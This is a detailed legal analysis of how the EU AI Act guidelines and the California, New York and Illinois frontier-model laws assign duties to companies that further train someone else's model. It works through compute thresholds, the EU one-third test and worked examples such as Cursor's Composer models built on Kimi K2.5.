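The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, sets duties for developers of general-purpose models and adds heavier ones when a model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It doesn't specify when these duties apply to a company that trains someone else's model further. The European Commission, which enforces this part of the law, decides this mainly by comparing the added compute with the original model's compute. The original's compute also counts towards the new model's total, so it can affect whether the heavier duties apply.

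### The rules in force

The test comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission published the text in July 2025 and formally issued it that November under the reference C(2025) 7719, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers of general-purpose AI* (2025). The provisions on modified models stayed the same, but in the November version the main test moved from paragraph 63 to paragraph 60 and the rule on reused weights moved from paragraph 121 to paragraph 118.

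The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. They do set out how the Commission reads the Act when it enforces it. They use three legal terms:

- A *provider* is a company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name.
- A model is probably *general-purpose* if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. Text includes code.
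- A general-purpose model has *systemic risk* if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can also designate models below that level.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. Its best-known changes postpone deadlines for high-risk AI systems and add two prohibitions. Those changes don't affect the test for modified models, because it is in the guidelines rather than the Act.

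The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine* (2026). Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information three weeks later, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

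### Further training by the original provider

The first step is to establish who did the further training. If the original provider did it, or paid someone else to do it, the Commission treats the result as the same model. A model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run and covers everything the provider does to it afterwards, including merging and distillation.

The provider therefore has to keep a running total. Kimi K2.5's total before post-training is about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, counting both K2's pretraining and the refresh. Two more refreshes of the same size would bring it to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold, although no single run would have come near it.

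The lifecycle rule can also delay a provider's duties. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and this extension covers a model's whole lifecycle. DeepSeek-V3 came out well before August 2025, so if DeepSeek offered it in the EU, V3.1 and V3.2 would seem to share its later deadline, even though V3.2 came out in December 2025. A third party gets no such extension. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that the rules should apply to anyone else who significantly changes an older model after 2 August 2025.

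It can be unclear who modified a model. For example, a customer who fine-tunes a closed model through the provider's service chooses the data but never holds the weights. The Commission decides such cases individually and suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor.

### The one-third test

If someone other than the original provider trains a model further, they become a provider only if the training significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

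The Commission gives three reasons for expecting a significant change at that level. The model's properties will have changed enough for regulators and other companies to need new documentation. The modifier will probably have used a lot of data, which matters for copyright. And if the original model had systemic risk, its provider couldn't reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change that risk. These reasons don't explain why the threshold is a third rather than a quarter or a half.

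The Commission's April 2025 consultation draft set a fixed threshold instead. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* puts it at about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a third of the 10²² FLOP at which the draft would have treated a model as general-purpose. Reaching the lower threshold would have taken 500 billion tokens of training for a 1-billion-parameter model, but only 16 billion for Kimi K2.5, which has 32 billion active parameters.

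The Commission argues for a relative threshold because training on a given amount of data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed threshold would be stricter for people who modify large models. A threshold set as a ratio is higher for larger models.

The ratio treats models of different sizes equally only if they trained on similar amounts of data, because the original's training compute depends on its data as well as its size. If two models have 10 billion parameters each, but one trained on 3 trillion tokens and the other on 30 trillion, a modifier can train the first on 1 trillion more tokens before exceeding a third of the original's training compute, and the second on 10 trillion more.

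### When the original's compute is unknown

Some providers never publish a compute figure. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines replace it with a fixed number:

- If the original has systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Otherwise it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.

These fallbacks are set as if the original model had only just reached the compute threshold for its class, so they are almost always stricter than a limit based on its actual compute, and sometimes far stricter. For an original model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit based on actual compute is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the fallback is about a ninetieth of that.

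For Thomson, the legal model built on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, the result depends on how much compute Alibaba used to pretrain Qwen. Thomson's developers added about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Qwen has 17 billion active parameters, so the added compute is more than a third of the pretraining compute if Alibaba used fewer than about 13.5 trillion tokens. The share is 30% at 15 trillion tokens and 13% at 36 trillion, the figure for the older Qwen3 family. Under the fallback, Thomson's added compute would be 14 times the limit.

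Whether the fallback applies depends on what counts as being able to estimate. Under the guidelines, compute estimates should be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement. An outsider guessing at Alibaba's token count can't honestly claim that accuracy. On a strict reading, the fallback applies and Thomson's developers are providers, assuming they offer the model in the EU. Under a more lenient reading, any reasonable estimate would be enough. The guidelines don't specify which reading is right.

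### What counts as training compute

The guidelines use "training compute" in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it means the compute that directly contributed to updating the model's parameters. For a model with systemic risk, and for checking whether a model has systemic risk, it means the cumulative compute, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

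The compute used to generate private synthetic data, meaning training data that a model generated and the developer didn't publish, counts towards the cumulative figure but not the narrow one. This includes the compute for any samples the developer threw away. Suppose a developer starts from a model trained with 7 × 10²³ FLOP, uses 1 × 10²³ FLOP to generate private data and another 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train on it. The modification is 29% of the original model's compute on the narrow meaning, and would be 43% on the cumulative one. The narrow meaning applies because both models are far below 10²⁵ FLOP, so the developer stays under a third.

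Under paragraph 118 of the guidelines, if a developer merges existing weights or uses them to initialise a new model, the compute that trained those weights counts towards the new model's cumulative total. This is close to lineage compute. The guidelines don't mention shared ancestors, but counting a shared ancestor's compute twice would add compute that nobody used.

Developers can leave out the following:

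- training the teacher in distillation
- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and safety testing
- experiments that contributed only lessons for the researchers
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning
- repeating calculations to save memory

The rules treat distillation slightly differently from a pure lineage count. For the specialists that DeepSeek trained for V3.2, for example, the rules exclude the compute used to train them but include the compute used to generate their outputs if DeepSeek kept those outputs private.

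Providers may count operations or estimate compute from chip time. For some dense models, the Commission gives the approximation 6 × parameters × tokens, where "parameters" means the total number of parameters. For a mixture-of-experts model, a developer should still count only the active parameters.

A footnote about long texts needs similar care. It treats the formula as reliable when a model has many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. At 128,000 tokens, that is about 11,000 parameters, so every modern language model meets the condition. The footnote was probably meant to refer to the width of the model's layers instead. By Kimi Team's figures, attention takes up most of K2's compute at that length, so a developer who relied on the footnote could leave out most of the compute in a long-text training stage.

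The 30% margin is relative to the reported figure, so if a provider reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the rules allow the true value to be anywhere from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider has to document its method and assumptions.

### What a modifier then has to do

| Compute used for the modification | New model's cumulative total | Modifier's duties as a model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a third of the original's | Any | Normally none |
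| More than a third | Up to 10²⁵ FLOP | Documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data, all for the modification only |
| More than a third | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | The duties above, plus those for systemic risk |

The duties in the middle row are fairly light. A modifier must document its changes and the data it added, but doesn't have to reconstruct the original provider's records. A company outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If the modifier releases its model under a genuinely open licence and doesn't charge for it, only the copyright policy and the data summary are required.

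Providers of models with systemic risk have much heavier duties, and releasing the model openly doesn't exempt them from any duties. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Because developers plan their compute in advance, the notification may be due before training ends.

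A provider can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced despite its training compute. The provider has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

If the original model already had systemic risk, a modifier that uses more than one third of the original's training compute automatically takes on the heavier duties. The guidelines have no separate paragraph for a model that starts below 10²⁵ FLOP and exceeds it after someone else's modification. Two rules together imply that the heavier duties apply there too, because the modifier has become a provider and the compute used to train the original counts towards its model's total.

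### Composer 2 and Composer 2.5

Cursor's models are a real example of that combination, assuming Cursor offers them in the EU. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5, and Cursor chose it as a base after running its own evaluations. The hosting company Fireworks ran the model to generate answers for reinforcement learning, but Cursor updated the weights on its own training system. Cursor is therefore the modifier, and it wasn't acting on Moonshot's behalf.

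Cursor's Lee Robinson said the base made up about a quarter of Composer 2's compute. If so, Cursor added about three times the base's compute, or nine times the one-third limit. If the base is counted as K2.5's full 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, Cursor added about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Early in that training, it would have passed the limit of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and become a provider. Its model would have reached a total of 10²⁵ FLOP soon after, once Cursor had added 4 × 10²⁴.

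Robinson may have meant only the K2.5 refresh, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same doubt applies to Composer 2.5, for which Cursor puts its own share at 85%.

| | "Base" means K2 and the refresh | "Base" means the refresh only |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2: added by Cursor | 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Composer 2: total | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Composer 2.5: added by Cursor | 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
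| Composer 2.5: total | 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The guidelines require both totals to include K2's pretraining, whichever way Robinson counted. In the right-hand column, Cursor's own training for Composer 2 is below 10²⁵ FLOP, so the model passes the threshold only because of the inherited compute.

"Compute" is ambiguous too. Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* reports Robinson's quarter as a share of the final model's training compute, while *Cursor’s new coding model rides on Kimi K2.5* reports it as a share of the pretraining. The second is hard to believe. With 32 billion active parameters, 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of continued pretraining would take about 94 trillion tokens, six times as many as K2's original pretraining, and Cursor's data was mostly code. Even with the smaller base, it would take 47 trillion. Reinforcement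 learning is less limited by the supply of text, because the model generates much of the text it learns from.

Robinson may also have been comparing chip-hours or cost. Cursor trained on Nvidia B300 chips in 8-bit and 4-bit number formats, according to its technical report, which gives no total in FLOP. These chips do far more operations per hour than older chips working in 16 bits, and the guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision. If Moonshot used older chips, its quarter of the chip-hours would be less than a quarter of the FLOP, and Cursor's totals would be higher than in the table.

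On the other hand, Cursor may have included work that the guidelines leave out. Its report describes trial runs on a smaller Qwen model and a separate system for evaluating the model during training, neither of which counts. The answers the model generated during reinforcement learning probably do count towards the cumulative total, since they are a kind of private synthetic data, though the guidelines don't mention reinforcement learning by name.

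None of this is likely to change the outcome for Composer 2. With the full base, almost nine tenths of Cursor's 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have to be excluded before the modification fell to a third of the base's compute, and more than three quarters before the total fell below 10²⁵. The margin is smaller in the right-hand column, but over half of Cursor's compute would still have to be excluded to bring the total below 10²⁵.

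The 85% for Composer 2.5 could instead be the share spent on Cursor's post-training and reinforcement learning, as handyai (2026) describes it in *Model Drop*. The other 15% might then include some continued pretraining by Cursor as well as Moonshot's work, which would make the true total higher.

It isn't clear whether the guidelines would treat Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 as one model, because the guidelines define a lifecycle by its large pretraining run, which Moonshot did. The answer makes little difference to whether Cursor has duties, since each model passes both tests separately, but it could affect whether Cursor has to notify the Commission once or twice.

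Cursor could still argue that the models aren't among the most advanced. On the company's own coding benchmark, Composer 2 scored 61.3, compared with 36.0 for Kimi K2.5 and 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. These scores support the view that the modification was significant, and they weaken Cursor's argument, at least for coding in March 2026. But a model this specialised may be well behind in other areas, and the Commission expects the bar for "most advanced" to rise over time.

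The question of inheritance may not arise for Cursor's next model. The company says it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

### A model above the threshold with no responsible provider

The one-third test leaves the gap described earlier, in which a model passes the threshold but no company has the extra duties. Suppose one company trains a model with 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a second company adds 2.5 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, but the second company added only 31% of the original compute, so it isn't a provider under the indicative test.

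With a single modifier, this gap is fairly narrow. A modifier that stays within the limit can increase a model's compute by at most a third, so the original must have used more than 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the total to pass 10²⁵. But within that range, a slightly larger modification can trigger all the systemic-risk duties, as it would if the second company used 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 2.5 × 10²⁴ and so exceeded the one-third limit.

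The permitted margin of error is much larger than that difference. If the true figure for the original is 30% lower, at 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the modification used 45% as much compute as the original. The second company is then the provider of a model with only 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the true figure is 30% higher, at 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the original had systemic risk from the start and the first company should have notified the Commission.

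The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could still find that a 31% modification changed the model significantly and treat the second company as a provider. That would be reasonable if the modified model were clearly more capable than the original, but a company that had relied on the published ratio would have grounds to object.

### Three developers in a row

Suppose a model is trained with 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and three unconnected companies then modify it in turn. Each company adds compute equal to 30% of the total used to make the model it received.

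| | Added compute | Total | Share of the model received | Share of the first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | – | 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | – | – |
| Company A | 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 30% | 30% |
| Company B | 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 30% | 39% |
| Company C | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.32 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 30% | 51% |

The result depends on which model counts as the "original". If it is the model each company received, no company's modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute, so no one has any duties, even though the total compute more than doubles and passes 10²⁵ FLOP at company B. If it is the first model, company B exceeds the one-third limit and becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk.

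The guidelines don't discuss chains like this. Their wording slightly favours the second reading, because they refer to "the provider of the original model", and company A never became a provider. The second reading also gives a better result, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. If companies B and C had each added 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as company A did, each addition would be 30% of the first model's compute, and the total would still reach 1.14 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

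A rule that added up all the modifications since the last provider would close the gap. Company B's total would include company A's work, so B would have to find out how much compute A had used. The same rule would stop one company from splitting a large modification into several small ones. The guidelines don't address such splitting either, although a regulator would probably treat several rounds of training by the same company as a single modification.

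### Criticism and possible revision

The main objection to the one-third test is that compute is a poor measure of how much a model has changed, so Pacchiardi and colleagues would look at the model's behaviour instead. The Commission partly accepts this objection. It calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and plans to keep looking for other criteria that smaller companies could easily use.

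The European Commission's *General FAQ* is less careful than its guidelines. The FAQ says that developers who modify a model become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original model's compute. A developer who read only that page could reasonably think the ratio is the whole test, but the guidelines treat it as an indication of a significant change.

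The word "exceptional" may also soon be out of date. In the guidelines, the Commission acknowledges that few modifications passed the one-third threshold in 2025 and expects the number to grow as modifiers use more compute. Composer 2 passed the threshold by a wide margin eight months after the Commission published the guidelines.

The Commission says that its approach to modifiers may change as technology and the market develop, and that it will review the guidelines when experience, enforcement or court rulings make this necessary. It could then amend or withdraw them. It can also change the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. Either change could alter a modifier's duties even if it does no further training, so a developer close to a limit should keep separate records of added and inherited compute.

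## Applying US frontier-model laws to a modified model

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law for developers of the largest AI models. All three laws set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's, and none has an equivalent to the EU's one-third criterion for modified models. They count later training toward a model's total, but it isn't clear whether a company must include training that someone else did.

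Suppose a software company with $2 billion in annual revenue downloads an open model that an unrelated developer trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company adds 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of its own training and releases the result in all three states. The model's lineage compute is 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which exceeds the 10²⁶ threshold, but the company used a fifth of the threshold amount.

### California's definitions

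The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. It defines models and developers separately, in wording that Counsel Stack reproduces from the state's code:

- A *frontier model* is a foundation model that took more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations to train. The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".
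- A *frontier developer* is a person who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet that specification.
- A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A foundation model must also be designed for general use, so a company that turns a general model into a specialised one could argue that the result is no longer covered.

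Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a model, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. The civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. The software company has enough revenue to be a large frontier developer, so if it is a frontier developer, it has these additional duties and can face the penalties.

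### Whether the base model's compute counts

On a cumulative reading, the software company is a frontier developer because its model took 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. The words "preceding foundation model" support this reading, since they show that the legislature had in mind models built on earlier ones. The definition of a frontier developer also refers back to the specification for models, so the same counting method arguably applies.

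Gluck describes the count as cumulative. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, also thinks the statute probably includes the base model's pretraining when a developer fine-tunes an open model. The law firm Cooley is more cautious. Its *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) warns that later training could push a model over the threshold, and advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether the law covers them. It doesn't discuss cases where a different company did the pretraining.

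The software company isn't a frontier developer on an own-use reading, because "has used, or intends to use" refers to the company's own actions. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written before the bill became law, takes this view and concludes that companies have no obligations when they fine-tune someone else's model. A reader objected in the comments that the bill contains no such exemption, and pointed to the sentence that counts the original training run.

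The post and the comment could both be right, because they rely on different definitions. The sentence about the original run determines whether the *model* is a frontier model. The duties fall on frontier *developers*, who must also meet a condition about their own use of compute. A model can therefore be a frontier model without anyone having those duties for it.

The own-use reading fits California's wording somewhat better. If the model's total were enough, the legislature could have stopped at "a person who has trained a frontier model", and the condition about what the person used would add very little. Under the cumulative reading, the condition could still serve to set timing, because "intends to use" brings a developer under the law before its training run reaches 10²⁶. However, the words "or initiated the training of" already largely serve that purpose.

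The legislative history gives the own-use reading a little more support. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill's targets as developers "who harness an extraordinarily high amount of compute power". That phrase fits the base model's developer better than it fits a company that adds compute equal to a fifth of the threshold. But the committee was summarising the bill for legislators and didn't discuss modified models.

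The rule about later training still has a purpose under the own-use reading, because it makes developers add up the compute they used themselves. If the base model's developer had done the extra 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training itself, it would be a frontier developer under either reading.

### What goes wrong under each reading

The cumulative reading could cover far too many companies. Anyone who fine-tuned an open model already trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would seem to become a frontier developer, however little compute they used. A court might exclude trivial changes because the definition refers to "other material modifications", but the law sets no minimum.

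Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively and has well over $500 million in revenue. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, it might technically be covered. This is unlikely for the Qwen models discussed so far, because Alibaba would have needed to train Qwen3.5-397B, Thomson's base model, on about 980 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 63 times as many tokens as Kimi Team used to pretrain K2. The example would be realistic with a much larger open model.

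Curl also points out that a modifier may not know the base model's training compute. SB 53 provides no fallback figure to use in that case. The software company, like the small company with the medical model, might be unable to tell whether its total exceeds the threshold, even though it knows precisely how much compute it used itself (2 × 10²⁵ FLOP).

The own-use reading, by contrast, can leave a model above the threshold with no frontier developer. If three unrelated companies train the same model in turn, each using 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the final model has a lineage total of 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but none of the three is a frontier developer. Curl worries that companies such as Cursor could offer models close to the frontier this way with little oversight. Composer 2.5 doesn't raise the issue yet, since its estimated total of 2.3–4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP is below the threshold on both readings.

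A corporate group might also be able to stay under the compute threshold by dividing training between subsidiaries. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue in determining whether a developer is large, but it has no similar rule for their compute. If one subsidiary did the pretraining and another did the rest, the group could argue that neither had used 10²⁶ FLOP. A court might well reject that argument, since the parent company could itself be the person who initiated the training.

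### Who could settle the question in California

The California Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, with the first report due by January 1, 2027. Its web page for the review, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, repeats the definitions without interpreting them. The department accepted public comments until June 1, 2026. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official tracker, showed no report filed as of August 2026.

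A clear recommendation from the department wouldn't settle the matter, because the department can only advise the legislature. Curl overstates its power in writing that it can update the definition. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but legislators replaced that power with the annual report. Unless they amend the law, a court will probably have to decide the question after the attorney general sues a company that modified someone else's model.

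The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The first two criteria favour a test based on the modifier's own compute, which the modifier can plan in advance. The third doesn't clearly favour either reading, because outsiders often know neither figure.

Curl proposes counting cumulative compute but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. That definition would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. It would exempt companies that only adapt a model for their own customers, although officials would have to decide what "substantial" means. It wouldn't help the software company find out how much compute went into its base model.

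### Releasing a substantially modified version

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report includes the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments in it.

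The Out of Control post objects that the text doesn't specify who modified the model. If a stranger substantially changes an open model, the original developer might have to publish a new report about a version it knows nothing about, and might be fined if it doesn't. The post proposes a sentence exempting original developers from duties over changes by unaffiliated third parties. New York and Illinois later copied the provision without adding such an exemption.

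The objection is weaker than it first appears, because the duty applies to *deploying* a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. If a stranger uploads a modified version, the stranger has deployed it, not the original developer. The case is harder when a developer hosts customers' modified versions on its own platform and offers them to other users. The developer is then making those versions available, so it may have to report on changes that a customer made.

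The "existing frontier model" doesn't have to be the developer's own. A company that is already a frontier developer because of some other model would seem to have to report if it released a substantially modified version of a competitor's frontier model, even if it added little compute. The software company has never trained a frontier model, so it wouldn't have to report under the own-use reading.

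None of the three laws defines "substantially". Large frontier developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A developer could base that decision on added compute, test results or both, and could face a penalty for not following its own rule.

### New York and distilled models

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered some models that inherit no weights. The version signed in December 2025 applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute, and to models made by distilling a frontier model. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes the distilled models as having similar or equivalent capabilities and compute costs above $5 million.

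At Heim and Koessler's rate of about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP, $5 million buys roughly 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and $100 million buys 1.4 × 10²⁶. A distilled model could therefore have been covered at about a twentieth of the compute required for an ordinary model to be covered. This makes some sense as a way to regulate models by capability, but officials would have had to decide whether two models had equivalent capabilities, which is harder than adding up compute.

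Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on March 27, 2026 that removed the cost test and the distillation clause. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, repeats California's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer almost word for word. A distilled model now counts as a frontier model only if its own total training compute exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP. Both readings of California's law are also possible for New York's.

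New York's law defines a "person" to include a group "acting in concert", and California's definitions have no equivalent. Two companies that agreed to split a training run could therefore count as one developer in New York. This doesn't affect the software company, because it had no such agreement with the developer of its base model.

New York's regulator, an office in the Department of Financial Services, has broad power to make rules and could use it to clarify how the state's law applies to modified models. California's Department of Technology, by contrast, can only make recommendations.

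The software company needs an answer soon, because large frontier developers must register by January 1, 2027, when the law takes effect, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Gluck gives the penalty for not registering as $1,000 a day. The company could register as a precaution, but would then have to pay a share of the office's costs and might find it harder to argue later that the law didn't apply.

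Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) concludes that a company isn't a frontier developer if it only licenses, hosts or builds applications on someone else's model. The software company did more, because it trained the weights further.

### Illinois's shorter definition

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, counts a model's compute the same way as California's law but defines developers differently. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for such a model. It omits the words "the person has used, or intends to use" from California's definition.

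This makes the cumulative reading easier to defend. The software company trained a model, and the computing power behind that model meets the specification if the original run counts. The own-use reading is still possible, since "using computing power" could describe only the training the person did. The change may have been meant only to shorten a clumsy sentence, so it would be risky to assume legislators meant to cover more companies.

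The answer matters most in Illinois, where large frontier developers must pay for an independent audit every year from January 1, 2028. Under the cumulative reading, the software company would need an audit because of a model for which it did less than a fifth of the training.

### SB 1047's fixed threshold for fine-tuning

California legislators had earlier passed a more explicit rule for modified models in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have applied to "covered models", which its final text defined as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, using compute worth over $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model.

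Below that level, the modified model was a derivative of the original, and the original developer's duty to take reasonable care extended to derivatives. An earlier draft from the California Legislature also distinguished derivatives from other models, and placed its pre-training duties on developers of a "nonderivative covered model".

For example, suppose the base model took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which would cost about $140 million at Heim and Koessler's rate and make it a covered model. If another company adds 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, the result is a derivative, and the original developer remains responsible. If the company instead adds 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of about $28 million, it becomes the developer of a new covered model.

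This fixed threshold is much easier for a modifier to apply than a ratio or a cumulative total. The modifier needs to know its own compute and whether the base is a covered model, but not exactly how much compute the base took. The test also leaves less doubt about who is responsible. Its main weakness is that the same amount of compute is a smaller share of the total as models grow. For example, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is 30% of the compute for a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP, but only 3% for one that took 10²⁷. The California Legislature's later text partly allowed for this, as it would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year.

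The fine-tuning rule also applied only to models that were already covered. It didn't address a base model just below the threshold, which is the software company's situation.

### Federal rules

Federal policy gives little guidance to someone who modifies a model. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models but gave no compute threshold, leaving that decision to the director of the National Security Agency. The firm thought in July that federal AI legislation was unlikely in the near term.

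The Commerce Department used the 10²⁶ figure in a January 2025 export rule, which would have restricted sending the weights of unpublished models abroad. In May 2025, days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule.

Federal action could change how the state laws work. Cooley notes that the White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws. If Congress instead adopted its own definition of a frontier model, California's Department of Technology would have to align its recommendations with that definition, as far as SB 53's purposes allow.

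### One derivative under each rule

The table applies each text to the software company's model, with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP inherited and 2 × 10²⁵ added. The costs are based on Heim and Koessler's rate, at which the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $77 million.

| Rule | How it applies | Who has duties for this model |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, cumulative reading | The total is above 10²⁶ FLOP | The software company, as a large frontier developer |
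| SB 53, own-use reading | The company used only 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Nobody |
| RAISE Act, original text | Even the total costs less than $100 million, and the model isn't distilled | Nobody |
| RAISE Act, amended text | Same wording as SB 53 | The software company or nobody, depending on the reading |
| SB 315 | Same count, but no explicit condition about the person's own use | Unsettled, with a stronger case for the software company |
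| SB 1047, final text | The base isn't a covered model, and even the total costs less than $100 million | Nobody |
| January 2025 export rule | Rescinded | Nobody |

The developer of the base model has no duties in any row of the table, because it stopped training at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In the EU, its model would be well above the threshold for systemic risk, but the software company would fall short of the one-third criterion because it added only 22% of the original compute.
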